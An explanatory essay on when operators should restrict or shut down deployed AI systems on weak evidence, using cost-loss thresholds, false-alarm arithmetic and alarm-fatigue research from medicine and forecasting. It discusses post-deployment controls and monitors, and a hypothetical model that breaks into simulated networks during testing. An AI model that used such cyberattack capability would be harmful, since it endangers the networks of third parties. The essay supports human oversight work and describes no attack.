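# Cheap AI restrictions on weak evidence and the risk of alarm fatigue

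## What is a restriction on weak evidence, and why might it cost credibility?

The operator of an AI system can restrict it after release by filtering some requests, barring some users, disconnecting a tool or taking the whole system offline. Operators sometimes act while the danger is still only a suspicion. This can be sensible when little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. But people who act on weak suspicions will often be wrong, and those who saw them act may pay less attention the next time. This worry is often called "alarm fatigue", though the phrase covers several things that researchers have studied separately in hospitals, weather forecasting and psychology laboratories.

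In a hypothetical case, a company sells access to a language model to 5,000 business customers, and 300 of them use a function that lets the model run code on the company's servers. In an internal test, the model uses this function to break into three of twenty simulated networks. The testers can't say whether a real attacker would gain anything, since free hacking tools might have done as well. They put the chance of a serious danger at about 5%. The company can switch off code execution this afternoon, or it can withdraw the model.

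Switching off the function is a partial restriction, which limits the system's users, functions or permissions but leaves it running. Withdrawing the model from all use is a full shutdown. Each measure has an action threshold, the lowest probability of danger at which the measure is worth the disruption it causes. The switch-off has the lower threshold because it inconveniences 300 customers, while the shutdown cuts off 5,000. A 5% probability of danger might be enough to justify the switch-off but far too low to justify the shutdown.

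### The range of measures

The company has more than two options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, drew on incident response in cybersecurity to list what a developer can do once a model is in use. They sorted the measures into shutdown and limits on users, how often people can call the model, capabilities or features, and use cases. More recent proposals are similar. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a scheme for matching access to capability, gives operators of the most capable systems five options after release: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire.

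Arranged roughly from cheapest to most expensive, the main measures and their costs are these:

| Measure | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | The operator, in staff time and computing; users, in some privacy |
| Blocking a class of requests | Users whose legitimate requests resemble the blocked ones; the operator, in computing |
| Limiting users | The people shut out, and those who must now prove who they are |
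| Removing tool access | Customers whose products depend on the tool |
| Full shutdown | Every customer and their own users; the operator, in revenue and reputation |

Extra monitoring is strictly a step that usually comes before a restriction, since it limits nobody's use. The order of the other rows can change from case to case. Barring a dozen suspicious accounts is less of a burden than a clumsy filter that blocks thousands of chemistry students, but a well-made filter can also impose little burden. Anthropic added a filter against weapons-related requests to its Claude Opus 4 model before it had determined that the model needed one. It expected the filter to require moderate extra computing and occasionally block a legitimate query.

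Shutting a model down is a much more severe restriction. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it can break the applications customers have built, send those customers to competitors and, in some industries, cause deaths. They also expect the harm to grow with time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. A company whose model already runs inside hospitals or power companies would hesitate much longer before withdrawing it.

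A restriction with few downsides is worth imposing only if it blocks the danger, and sometimes it won't. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company considers cutting off the public while keeping access for vetted customers. It decides against this because the attackers could break into the vetted customers' accounts and continue. Such restrictions are also of little use for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and run.

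Developers have been vaguer about when to use these measures than about what they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety commitments, quotes one company that would reduce access, roll back to an earlier version, or remove the model from the market "as a last resort". The company named these measures but not their action thresholds, and the reviewers wanted to know what exactly would trigger a pause or a withdrawal.

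### Hits, misses and two ways of counting false alarms

Once it is known whether a suspected danger was real, the decision to act or not falls into one of four boxes. Forecasters use the same table to grade predictions. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, the US government's forecaster of solar storms, calls the fourth box "correct rejections", but "correct inaction" is plainer for restrictions. The counts in the table come from tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began making in March 1884, twice a day, for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, reproduces them.

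| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or restriction issued | Hit (28) | False alarm (72) |
| No warning or restriction | Miss (23) | Correct inaction (2,680) |

A false alarm is a warning or restriction issued when the suspected danger is absent. A miss is a real danger that prompted neither. Two common ways of measuring how often false alarms happen produce very different figures.

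The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Finley had 2,752 cases without a tornado and forecast a tornado in 72 of them:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{72}{72 + 2680} \approx 2.6\%$$

The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and 72 times none came:

$$\text{false-alarm ratio} = \frac{72}{72 + 28} = 72\%$$

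Finley rarely raised an alarm on a quiet day, but most of his alarms were wrong. Quiet cases outnumbered tornadoes by about 54 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of them outnumbered his correct alarms. Accuracy is no help in judging forecasts of dangers this rare. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, and a critic noticed that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

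Even specialists confuse the two measures. In *Corrigendum* (2009), a note in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, researchers corrected this mistake in their own earlier paper. They surveyed 26 articles that used the terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They suggested calling the rate the "probability of false detection" instead.

The ratio matters more for credibility because it is closer to what an audience experiences. The company's customers hear about the models it restricts but not about those it tested, found harmless and left alone, and they would need a count of those to work out the rate.

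The four boxes also apply only if the truth comes out. Suppose the company switches off code execution and keeps testing. If better tests show that the model gives attackers nothing beyond what free tools offer, the company has a benign finding, which is later evidence that the suspected danger was absent or much smaller than feared. If the new tests give conflicting results, or an update changes the model before anyone can repeat the old ones, the company has an inconclusive finding, which is evidence that neither establishes the danger nor rules it out. This does not make the restriction a false alarm, though an impatient customer may well count it as one.

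A company can lose credibility even when the danger was real and its restriction prevented an attack. Because no attack happens, outsiders can't distinguish the restriction from one that was never needed, unless the company can show what the attackers were trying to do.

### Restricting and warning

A public restriction reduces exposure, since nobody can use the function while it is off, and people who notice it learn that someone thinks the system is dangerous. A restriction that nobody notices only reduces exposure. For example, if a company lowers a limit that no customer ever reached, it gets whatever protection the lower limit gives, and nobody will trust its warnings less if the danger proves imaginary.

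American product regulation separates the two. The federal rule on recalls, as reproduced by FindLaw, treats how far down the distribution chain a recall should reach and whether to warn the public as separate elements of a recall strategy. Under *Public Warning and Notification of Recalls* (2019), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), public warnings are for urgent situations in which other means of preventing use look inadequate. If a firm's records show that a product went only to known buyers, a direct message to those buyers may be enough. The recall still appears in a weekly public list, but without a public warning. The FDA also discourages firms from softening the warnings they issue. For instance, a firm should not say that it is acting out of "an abundance of caution" once people have fallen ill.

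An AI company can't separate the two as easily, because 300 customers will notice when code execution stops working. People might take a precaution as a sign of danger, or it might reassure them. The closest experiments on this question concern mobile-phone radiation, where authorities have often recommended precautions without any established harm.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 people in Austria a short text saying that, according to an international commission, current exposure limits protect the public adequately. Some of them also read about a precaution, such as stricter limits in Switzerland or keeping transmitters away from schools, and they reported feeling more threatened on a seven-point scale. Before reading the text, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, so chance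 differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation. In a second experiment, with 84 people, reading about a plan to involve residents in choosing sites did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust in public health protection. Wiedemann and Schütz conceded that the effects were small, and the participants came from a single university.

*RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece, that mostly did not reproduce this result. Participants who read simple tips on reducing their own exposure were no more worried and no less trusting than those who read basic information. They did see more risk for people who take no precautions. Adding an explanation of what "precaution" means did not help, and it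 increased perceived risk compared with the basic text.

The two results may be compatible. The 2005 texts described steps by authorities and communities, while the 2026 texts gave advice that individuals could choose whether to follow. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues also note that earlier studies often found the effect with brief or institutional information. A company that disables part of its own product is doing something more like the steps in the 2005 texts. Observers might well take this as a sign of danger, but the evidence is thin and comes from another field.

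If people take a restriction as a warning, they can later decide that the warning was wrong. The damage to credibility from a false alarm is the expected loss from people heeding later warnings less because of it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models a version of this effect for weather forecasts by letting users' compliance depend on how readily the forecaster issues a warning, which the standard model left out.

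### Alarm fatigue, the cry-wolf effect and lying

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms because they are exposed to many, most of which need no action. Nurses are the typical example. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites research showing that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that over 80% of alarms need no clinical response. Many of these alarms may still be accurate, since a monitor can correctly detect a change that does not matter.

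Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the research, found that many publications defined it only loosely or not at all, although most mentioned too many alarms, dulled attention and late responses. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* includes distrust of later alarms in its definition.

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people believe a warning less, or respond to it less, because earlier warnings from the same source proved false. It can happen after only a few warnings. Residents who have evacuated twice for hurricanes that missed may stay home the third time, and a minister who has twice heard that a model was too dangerous to release may disregard the third warning. In the invented case, both problems could arise in the same week. The company's security staff could develop alarm fatigue from sorting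 through thousands of automatic flags from the extra monitoring, while the cry-wolf effect could occur among its customers and regulators, who hear from it perhaps twice a year.

People may respond less to warnings even when they still believe them. A shepherd who could lose his whole flock may be right to shout when there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a wolf. His neighbours own no sheep and would lose a morning's work by coming, so they may stay in their fields unless the chance is nearer one in ten, even if they fully believe his warning.

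The boy in Aesop's fable knew that there was no wolf and shouted to trick the villagers. The moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. The company in the invented case, by contrast, has not lied if it says that there is a 5% chance of danger and there turns out to be none, which should happen 95% of the time.

How much should such an outcome hurt the company, then? Suppose a customer is undecided, at even odds, whether the company's estimates are sound or whether it sees dangers where there are none. If the estimates are sound, a benign finding had a 95% chance; if the company imagines dangers, it was certain. By Bayes' rule the customer's confidence in the company should slip from 50% to just under 49%:

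$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.487$$

Twenty unrelated benign findings in a row would lower the customer's confidence from 50% to about 26%, a real but slow loss. Confidence falls much faster if the customer never heard the 5% estimate and took the restriction to mean that the model was almost certainly dangerous, say with 90% probability. A single benign finding then cuts confidence from 50% to about 9%.

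## How much evidence does a cheap restriction need, and how many false alarms follow?

The company in the invented case has to weigh the definite downside of switching off code execution against a loss that will probably never happen.

Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real and $L$ the average loss if it is real and nobody acts. A measure costs $c$ and prevents a fraction $e$ of the loss. Doing nothing then costs $pL$ on average. Acting costs $c$ for certain, plus the part of the loss that the measure fails to prevent, $p(1-e)L$. Acting is better when

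$$c + p(1-e)L < pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{eL}$$

The fraction on the right, the action threshold, is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent if the danger were real.

### The same rule in medicine and weather forecasting

Doctors face this choice when they must treat or not treat without knowing whether the patient is ill. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer published a rule for it in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

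$$\frac{1}{1 + B/H} = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

where $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy person and $B$ the net benefit of treating a sick one. For an AI restriction, $H$ is simply $c$. The net benefit $B$ is $eL - c$, because restricting a dangerous system prevents $eL$ of loss but still costs $c$. Putting these in gives the threshold derived above:

$$\frac{c}{c + (eL - c)} = \frac{c}{eL}$$

The medical rule looks different only because it subtracts the cost of treatment before counting the benefit. Mixing the two conventions gives the wrong threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treat a missed cyberattack as ten times as bad as a needless investigation, so they escalate alerts with more than a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of being an attack. Treating the 10 as the whole loss, before subtracting the cost of investigating, would give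 1/10 instead. The error is small here but grows as the cost of investigating approaches the loss from a missed attack.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting a risk twice. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, the probability of disease already includes the risk of that event, so they shouldn't multiply by it again. The AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its 5% is the probability that the model helps attackers, not the probability of an attack, so $L$ has to account for the chance that no attacker uses the model. If attackers would use one in twenty such models for an attack that does 20,000 units of damage, $L$ is 1,000.

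Weather forecasters use a simpler version, the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces back to 1922. In this model, protection costs $C$ and prevents the whole loss $L$, so $e$ is 1 and the user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds $C/L$. The few published estimates of this ratio are low, and people in the trades they cover routinely act on dangers that probably won't materialise. Richardson cites 3% for people drying raisins outdoors, 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads.

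It is less clear that doctors follow the rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues call the rule one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but report that clinicians have not used it widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors treat patients.

### A partial restriction and a full shutdown compared

Suppose that one unit is $10,000 and that the company's $L$ is 1,000 units. Withdrawing the model costs 100 and prevents 95% of the loss, since some attackers may already have got what they wanted. Switching off code execution costs only 2, but it prevents just 40%, because the model can still write attack code for people to run on their own machines. The two action thresholds are

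$$\text{full shutdown: } \frac{100}{0.95 \times 1000} \approx 10.5\% \qquad \text{partial restriction: } \frac{2}{0.4 \times 1000} = 0.5\%$$

The company's 5% suspicion is ten times what the switch-off needs and less than half of what the shutdown needs.

These thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing. Once the partial restriction is available, the company should compare the shutdown with that instead. Moving from one to the other costs an extra 98 and prevents an extra 550, because the shutdown prevents 950 and the restriction 400. The shutdown is therefore worth its extra cost only above

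$$\frac{100 - 2}{950 - 400} = \frac{98}{550} \approx 17.8\%$$

The table gives the average total cost of each choice, including the loss that gets through.

| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Partial restriction | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **2** | 3.2 | 100.1 |
| 5% | 50 | **32** | 102.5 |
| 12% | 120 | **74** | 106 |
| 30% | 300 | 182 | **115** |

At 12%, shutting down is better than doing nothing but worse than restricting, so a company that considers only the first two options would withdraw the model unnecessarily. A cheap restriction lets the company act on much weaker evidence, and also gives it a reason to wait for stronger evidence before shutting the model down.

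When similar restrictions are added one after another, each has less loss left to prevent and so needs more evidence. After the switch-off, 600 of the original 1,000 units of loss remain. A second measure that also causes 2 units of loss and prevents 40% of the remaining loss would save 240 units, so its threshold is 0.83%, compared with 0.5% for the switch-off.

### Why cheapness is not enough

A restriction that costs 2 but prevents only 1% of the loss has a threshold of 2/10, or 20%, almost twice the 10.5% at which a shutdown beats doing nothing. If it prevents only 0.2%, the threshold is 100%, and the restriction has no net benefit even when the danger is certain. In this example, a restriction that costs 2 must prevent more than 1.9% of the loss to need less evidence than the shutdown.

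Companies know $c$ far better than $e$. A company can count the customers who use a function, but it has to guess whether attackers will find a way around a restriction, as they could in O'Brien and colleagues' vetted-access scenario. A company that judges restrictions only by how little they disrupt customers will tend to choose ones that do little to hinder attackers.

Doctors have a similar problem with drugs that do not always work. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extended Pauker and Kassirer's rule to include the risk that a treatment fails. In the simple version used here, a restriction that is certain to prevent 40% of the loss has the same threshold as one with a 40% chance of preventing all of it, because the threshold depends on the average share of the loss prevented.

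### Counting the false alarms

A low threshold leads to more restrictions, and most of them will fall on harmless systems. Signal detection theory provides a way to count them. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Wherever the doctor sets the cut-off, some healthy people will be above it or some sick people below it, and moving it to reduce one error increases the other.

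In the standard version, both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024, *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*). The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime") and measures how well the test separates the groups.

Now suppose a regulator tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous. Harmless systems score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so $d'$ is 2. The costs and losses are those of the earlier example. To find how many systems the regulator restricts at the 0.5% threshold, first turn the probabilities into odds. Before any test, the odds that a system is dangerous are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The threshold of 0.5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 199. The test score therefore has to satisfy

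$$\frac{1}{99} \times \text{likelihood ratio} \geq \frac{1}{199}, \quad\text{so}\quad \text{likelihood ratio} \geq \frac{99}{199} \approx 0.497$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a dangerous system gets a given score than a harmless one does. With these two normal distributions, a score of $x$ has a likelihood ratio of $e^{2x-2}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the effectiveness of a measure). Solving for $x$ gives the cut-off:

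$$x = 1 + \frac{\ln 0.497}{2} \approx 0.65$$

About 25.8% of the 990 harmless systems, or 255, score above the cut-off of 0.65. Scores for the dangerous systems centre on 2, and about 91.1% of these systems, or 9 out of 10, are above the cut-off. For the shutdown, the same calculation starts from a threshold of 10.5%, or odds of 2 to 17.

| | Partial restriction at 0.5% | Full shutdown at 10.5% |
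|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed | 0.497 | 11.6 |
| Cut-off score | 0.65 | 2.23 |
| Dangerous systems caught, of 10 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Harmless systems affected, of 990 | 255 | 13 |
| False-alarm rate | 25.8% | 1.3% |
| False-alarm ratio | 97% | 76% |

The lower threshold catches five more dangerous systems and restricts 242 more harmless ones. About 97% of the restrictions are false alarms, even though the regulator's probabilities are exactly right. The proportion is even higher at the cut-off, where systems have a 0.5% probability of danger and 199 out of 200 are harmless.

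The 255 false alarms have a lower direct cost, though, than the 13 mistaken shutdowns. At 2 units each they cost 510 units, compared with about 1,300 for the shutdowns. The average total of all costs and remaining losses is 10,000 units if the regulator does nothing about the 1,000 systems, about 7,800 if it can only shut systems down, about 6,900 if it can only restrict them, and about 6,100 if it can do either. With both options, it shuts down three dangerous systems and six harmless ones, and restricts six dangerous and 249 harmless ones. These totals exclude any loss of credibility, which could be greater from hundreds of small mistakes than from a dozen large ones.

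Because the 0.5% threshold is below the 1% of systems that are dangerous, every system qualifies for restriction before anyone tests it. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that always acting is cheaper than never acting when an event's frequency, or base rate, exceeds the cost-loss ratio. Here, restricting all 1,000 systems would cost 8,000, while leaving them alone would cost 10,000. Testing is useful because it lets the regulator leave 735 harmless systems unrestricted, although it misses about one dangerous one. The regulator still restricts some systems whose scores are evidence of harmlessness, because that evidence is too weak to bring the probability of danger below the threshold. A likelihood ratio of 0.497, for example, roughly halves the odds that a system is dangerous, yet customers who hear that the system "did not pass"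 would wrongly conclude that the test found evidence of danger.

Trying to be right as often as possible would be a poor alternative. Under Maniscalco and colleagues' formula for the most accurate cut-off, the regulator would act only on scores above 3.3. It would average one false alarm for every two batches of 1,000 systems but catch only about one of the ten dangerous systems in each batch.

Swets and colleagues describe the same trade-off in breast screening. In their illustrative figures, lowering the threshold from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer finds 15 more of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women. Only a better test can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. If $d'$ rose from 2 to 3 in the AI example, the 0.5% threshold would restrict about 100 harmless systems instead of 255 and catch slightly more of the dangerous ones. With a $d'$ of 1,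 it would restrict about 570 harmless systems.

The calculation also treats the systems as unrelated. But one company may release ten versions of a model, and a flaw in one test could produce false alarms for all of them in the same week. The average number of false alarms would stay the same, but they would come in clusters.

### A measured case: stopping robots

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether alarms on simulated robot arms were worth acting on. AI models controlled the arms using camera images and written instructions. Software monitors checked for signs that an attempt was failing, and an alarm could trigger a stop, a reset and a new attempt.

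One monitor tracked the time since the robot arm last moved more than a centimetre between checkpoints. With the first of the two AI models, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 88% of these. It typically raised the alarm at step 133, and a failing attempt would have ended by itself at step 220, so stopping saved only 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset under the researchers' chosen weighting. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again and might fail the next time.

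With these figures, stopping on an alarm reduced resets per completed task only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. The researchers set the monitor's cut-off to give a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of attempts, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms took 0.0835 more resets per completed task than ignoring them (95% confidence interval 0.0294 to 0.1392). Ignoring them took about 0.30 resets per task, so the monitor increased resets by about 28%.

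Pauker and Kassirer's rule explains how such a sensitive alarm could do harm. The harm of a needless stop is 1.24 and the benefit of a justified one is 0.09, so stopping an attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of failure is above 93%. Only about 66% of the attempts that set off the alarm were failing. The result was similar for the second AI model, which had a false-alarm rate of 7.04% against a break-even rate of 0.45%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3%.

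Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried a gentler response than a reset, in which an alarm made the arm pause, let go of the object if necessary, draw back and carry on. This cut the extra cost of acting on the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor, but still showed no clear saving over ignoring them. When the researchers chose the cut-offs to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on new attempts.

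The study's main lesson for restrictions is that a good detection score is little guide to whether acting on the alarm is worthwhile. The standard scores for detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but a comparison of costs with those of never intervening favoured them in none of 15. Some monitors did save money where failures were more common, including one on a deliberately weakened robot that failed 34% of the time. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, and the researchers chose the costs. The study does not imply that alarms about dangerous AI systems aren't worth acting on, because a failed attempt in the simulator lost only time, whereas the invented company stands to lose 500 times the cost of its restriction.

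### When the numbers are guesses

The robot researchers could count failures and measure delays, but a company facing a new AI danger has no such record, and $L$ is usually its least reliable estimate. If the true loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the thresholds fall to 0.05% for the switch-off and 1.05% for the shutdown. If it is only 100, the threshold for the switch-off rises to 5% and the shutdown is never worth it. Weather researchers have the same difficulty, even with far better data. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reports that assumptions about losses and prevention costs often substantially change the conclusions drawn from forecasting skill alone.

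The ratio between the two thresholds does not depend on $L$, which is in both denominators and cancels. With these costs and effects, the partial restriction needs about one twenty-first of the probability that a full shutdown needs, whether the possible loss is a thousand units or a million. The argument that cheap and reasonably effective measures need less evidence is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how much they need.

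The base rate is equally hard to know and directly affects the number of false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how values should influence scientific standards of evidence, argue that nobody can set such a threshold properly without information on base rates. A worked example from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, illustrates this. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the required likelihood ratio is 0.9, given the example's figures for harm and benefit. If 1% had it, the required ratio under the same formula would be 9.9, eleven times as high.

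Suppose the regulator believes that 10 in 1,000 systems are dangerous when only one is. It keeps its cut-off at 0.65, restricts about 257 harmless systems and has a 91% chance of catching the dangerous one. The restrictions cause about 516 units of loss and prevent about 365 on average, so restricting nothing would have been better. Had the regulator known the true rate, it would have raised the cut-off, restricted about 35 harmless systems and prevented more loss than it caused. A regulator that sees few of its suspicions confirmed should treat this as a reason to lower its estimate of the base rate, although 97% false alarms would not be surprising even if the original estimate were correct.

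The rule also assumes that a stated 5% means one chance in twenty. Forecasters can check this against thousands of past forecasts and correct a consistent bias, as Richardson recommends. When probabilities are unreliable, even a sound formula can set a bad threshold. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared ways of deciding when a software assistant should offer unrequested help. With uncalibrated probabilities, a simple 50% threshold caught 92% of the occasions when help was welcome, and about 28% of its offers were unwanted. With the same probabilities, a threshold calculated from the costs of missed occasions and unwanted offers caught only 39%, and 40% of its offers were unwanted. AI developers have few resolved cases against which to check their probabilities, so a threshold of "0.5%" is more precise than anyone's estimates.

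### Whose costs, and whose losses

So far, a single decision-maker has borne all the costs and losses. In the invented case, customers bear much of the cost of switching off code execution, and strangers whose networks the attackers enter would bear most of the damage. A company that bears the full cost of 2 but would suffer only a fifth of the loss has a private threshold of 2/(0.4 × 200), or 2.5%. It would leave code execution on at a probability of 1% or 2%, even though switching it off would be better overall. An official who would be blamed for an attack but bears none of the cost of restrictions has a threshold close to zero and would restrict almost anything.

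Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that it is often unclear whether the chosen balance between misses and false alarms matches the values of the people affected. Decision-makers may be unwilling to state that balance, or unaware of it. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues account for differing values by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight. If customers consider a unit of disruption twice as bad as a unit of attack damage, the threshold for the switch-off doubles from 0.5% to 1%. That is still far below 5%, so in this case customers and the company could weigh the two harms differently and still agree on the restriction. How much harm actual AI restrictions have caused is a separate, factual question.

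Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong aim when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Stephenson simulated a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that occurs once in 30 days, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. A false-alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average losses, but a rate of 23% was best for limiting losses in an unusually bad month. Someone who fears disaster more than steady small expenses should therefore accept more false alarms than the simple rule allows. For AI, this lowers the threshold for any effective restriction, including a shutdown, but it does not justify a cheap restriction that would fail in the case people fear.

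### Reversible measures and the value of waiting

The company can gather better evidence before making a final decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* added this option in 1980. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a doctor who could order a test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test and follow the result in between.

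Suppose the company could buy a perfect test with an instant result. If the model proved dangerous, the company would shut it down, at a total cost of 150 including the loss that the shutdown doesn't prevent. If it proved harmless, the company would do nothing. At a 5% probability of danger, this plan would cost 7.5 on average before paying for the test, compared with 32 for restricting the model without testing. The company should therefore pay up to 24.5 for the test, about twelve times what the restriction itself costs. If the test cost 20, it would be worth buying at any probability between 4% and 80%. Below 4%, the company should use the restriction alone, or do nothing if the probability is under 0.5%. Above 80%, it should shut the model down without testing.

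The company has to decide whether to restrict the model while it runs a good test. Suppose the test takes a month and all the losses above build up evenly over a year. The expected loss for that month is about 4.2 if the model is left unrestricted and about 2.7 if it is restricted. So the company should restrict the model during the test, and lift the restriction if the finding turns out to be benign.

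A measure that the company can undo needs less evidence when waiting could cause irreversible damage, but not in every case. A one-month shutdown loses only 8.3 units instead of 100, but if the danger builds up evenly, it also prevents only a twelfth as much damage, so the threshold is still 10.5%. If a single attack in the coming month could do the whole 1,000 units of damage, the same shutdown would lose 8.3 units to prevent 950, and a probability of 0.9% would justify it.

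Shutdowns can be hard to undo, however, because customers who depend on the model may move to a competitor in the first week and stay there. If this raised the cost of a month offline from 8.3 to 60 units, the threshold would be 6.3%, and the company's 5% suspicion would no longer justify a shutdown. Switching off one function is less likely to drive customers away for good, so a partial restriction is often easier to reverse as well as cheaper.

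The case for a temporary measure also depends on the test giving an answer. If the result after a month is inconclusive and the probability is still 5%, the company must decide again whether to bear the cost of a one-month shutdown. A one-month shutdown renewed eleven times costs as much as the year-long shutdown it was supposed to avoid.

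## Why do operators respond less after many false alarms?

The regulator in the earlier example restricted 264 systems to catch nine dangerous ones. If each restriction began as an alert that someone had to investigate, about 97% of the alerts would be false. Nurses, doctors and air traffic controllers have long worked with alarms that are often false, and researchers have studied whether they respond less as a result, and why.

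### Three explanations

Operators may respond less because of habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps repeating, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. They may also be overloaded, with more alarms than they have time or attention to examine. They may also have learned that most alarms are false and adjusted their behaviour.

| Explanation | When responses should weaken | What should restore them |
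|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same alarm keeps repeating, even if it is usually right | A new sound or appearance, or a break |
| Overload | Alarms and other demands pile up, even if the alarms are usually right | Fewer alarms or simpler work |
| Adjustment | A larger share of alarms is false, even if there are few of them | More accurate alarms |

An experimenter can separate the effects of the number of alarms, their repetition and the share that are false by changing one condition at a time, for instance by making more alarms false while keeping their number fixed. This is harder in a real workplace. A hospital that lowers an alarm's threshold increases all three at once.

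Operators can adjust by probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as are true. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 80% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 80% of the time, while one who responds to a random 80% is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Matching does far more damage when true alarms are rare and misses are more harmful. A reviewer who matched on the regulator's 264 alerts would open nine at random and find, on average, 0.3 of the nine dangerous systems. Under the threshold rule, a reviewer with no other information should open either all of the alerts or none. Someone who skips most alerts because most are false may be right about how many are false but still be wrong to skip them.

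### Alarms and reminders in medicine

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors sounded 381,560 alarms, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Including silent text alerts raises the daily figure per bed to about 1,250, so estimates of alarm load depend heavily on what researchers count.

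Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Drew and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but it is a false-alarm ratio because it measures the share of alarms that were false. The overall figure may not be typical, since 45% of the alarms they judged came from one patient whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels. The ratio also varied widely by type of alarm. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false, compared with 97% of those for an unusually slow ventricular rhythm, so nurses have reason to give more attention to the more reliable types.

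Even true alarms often needed no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. Guidelines do not call for drug treatment of shorter episodes.

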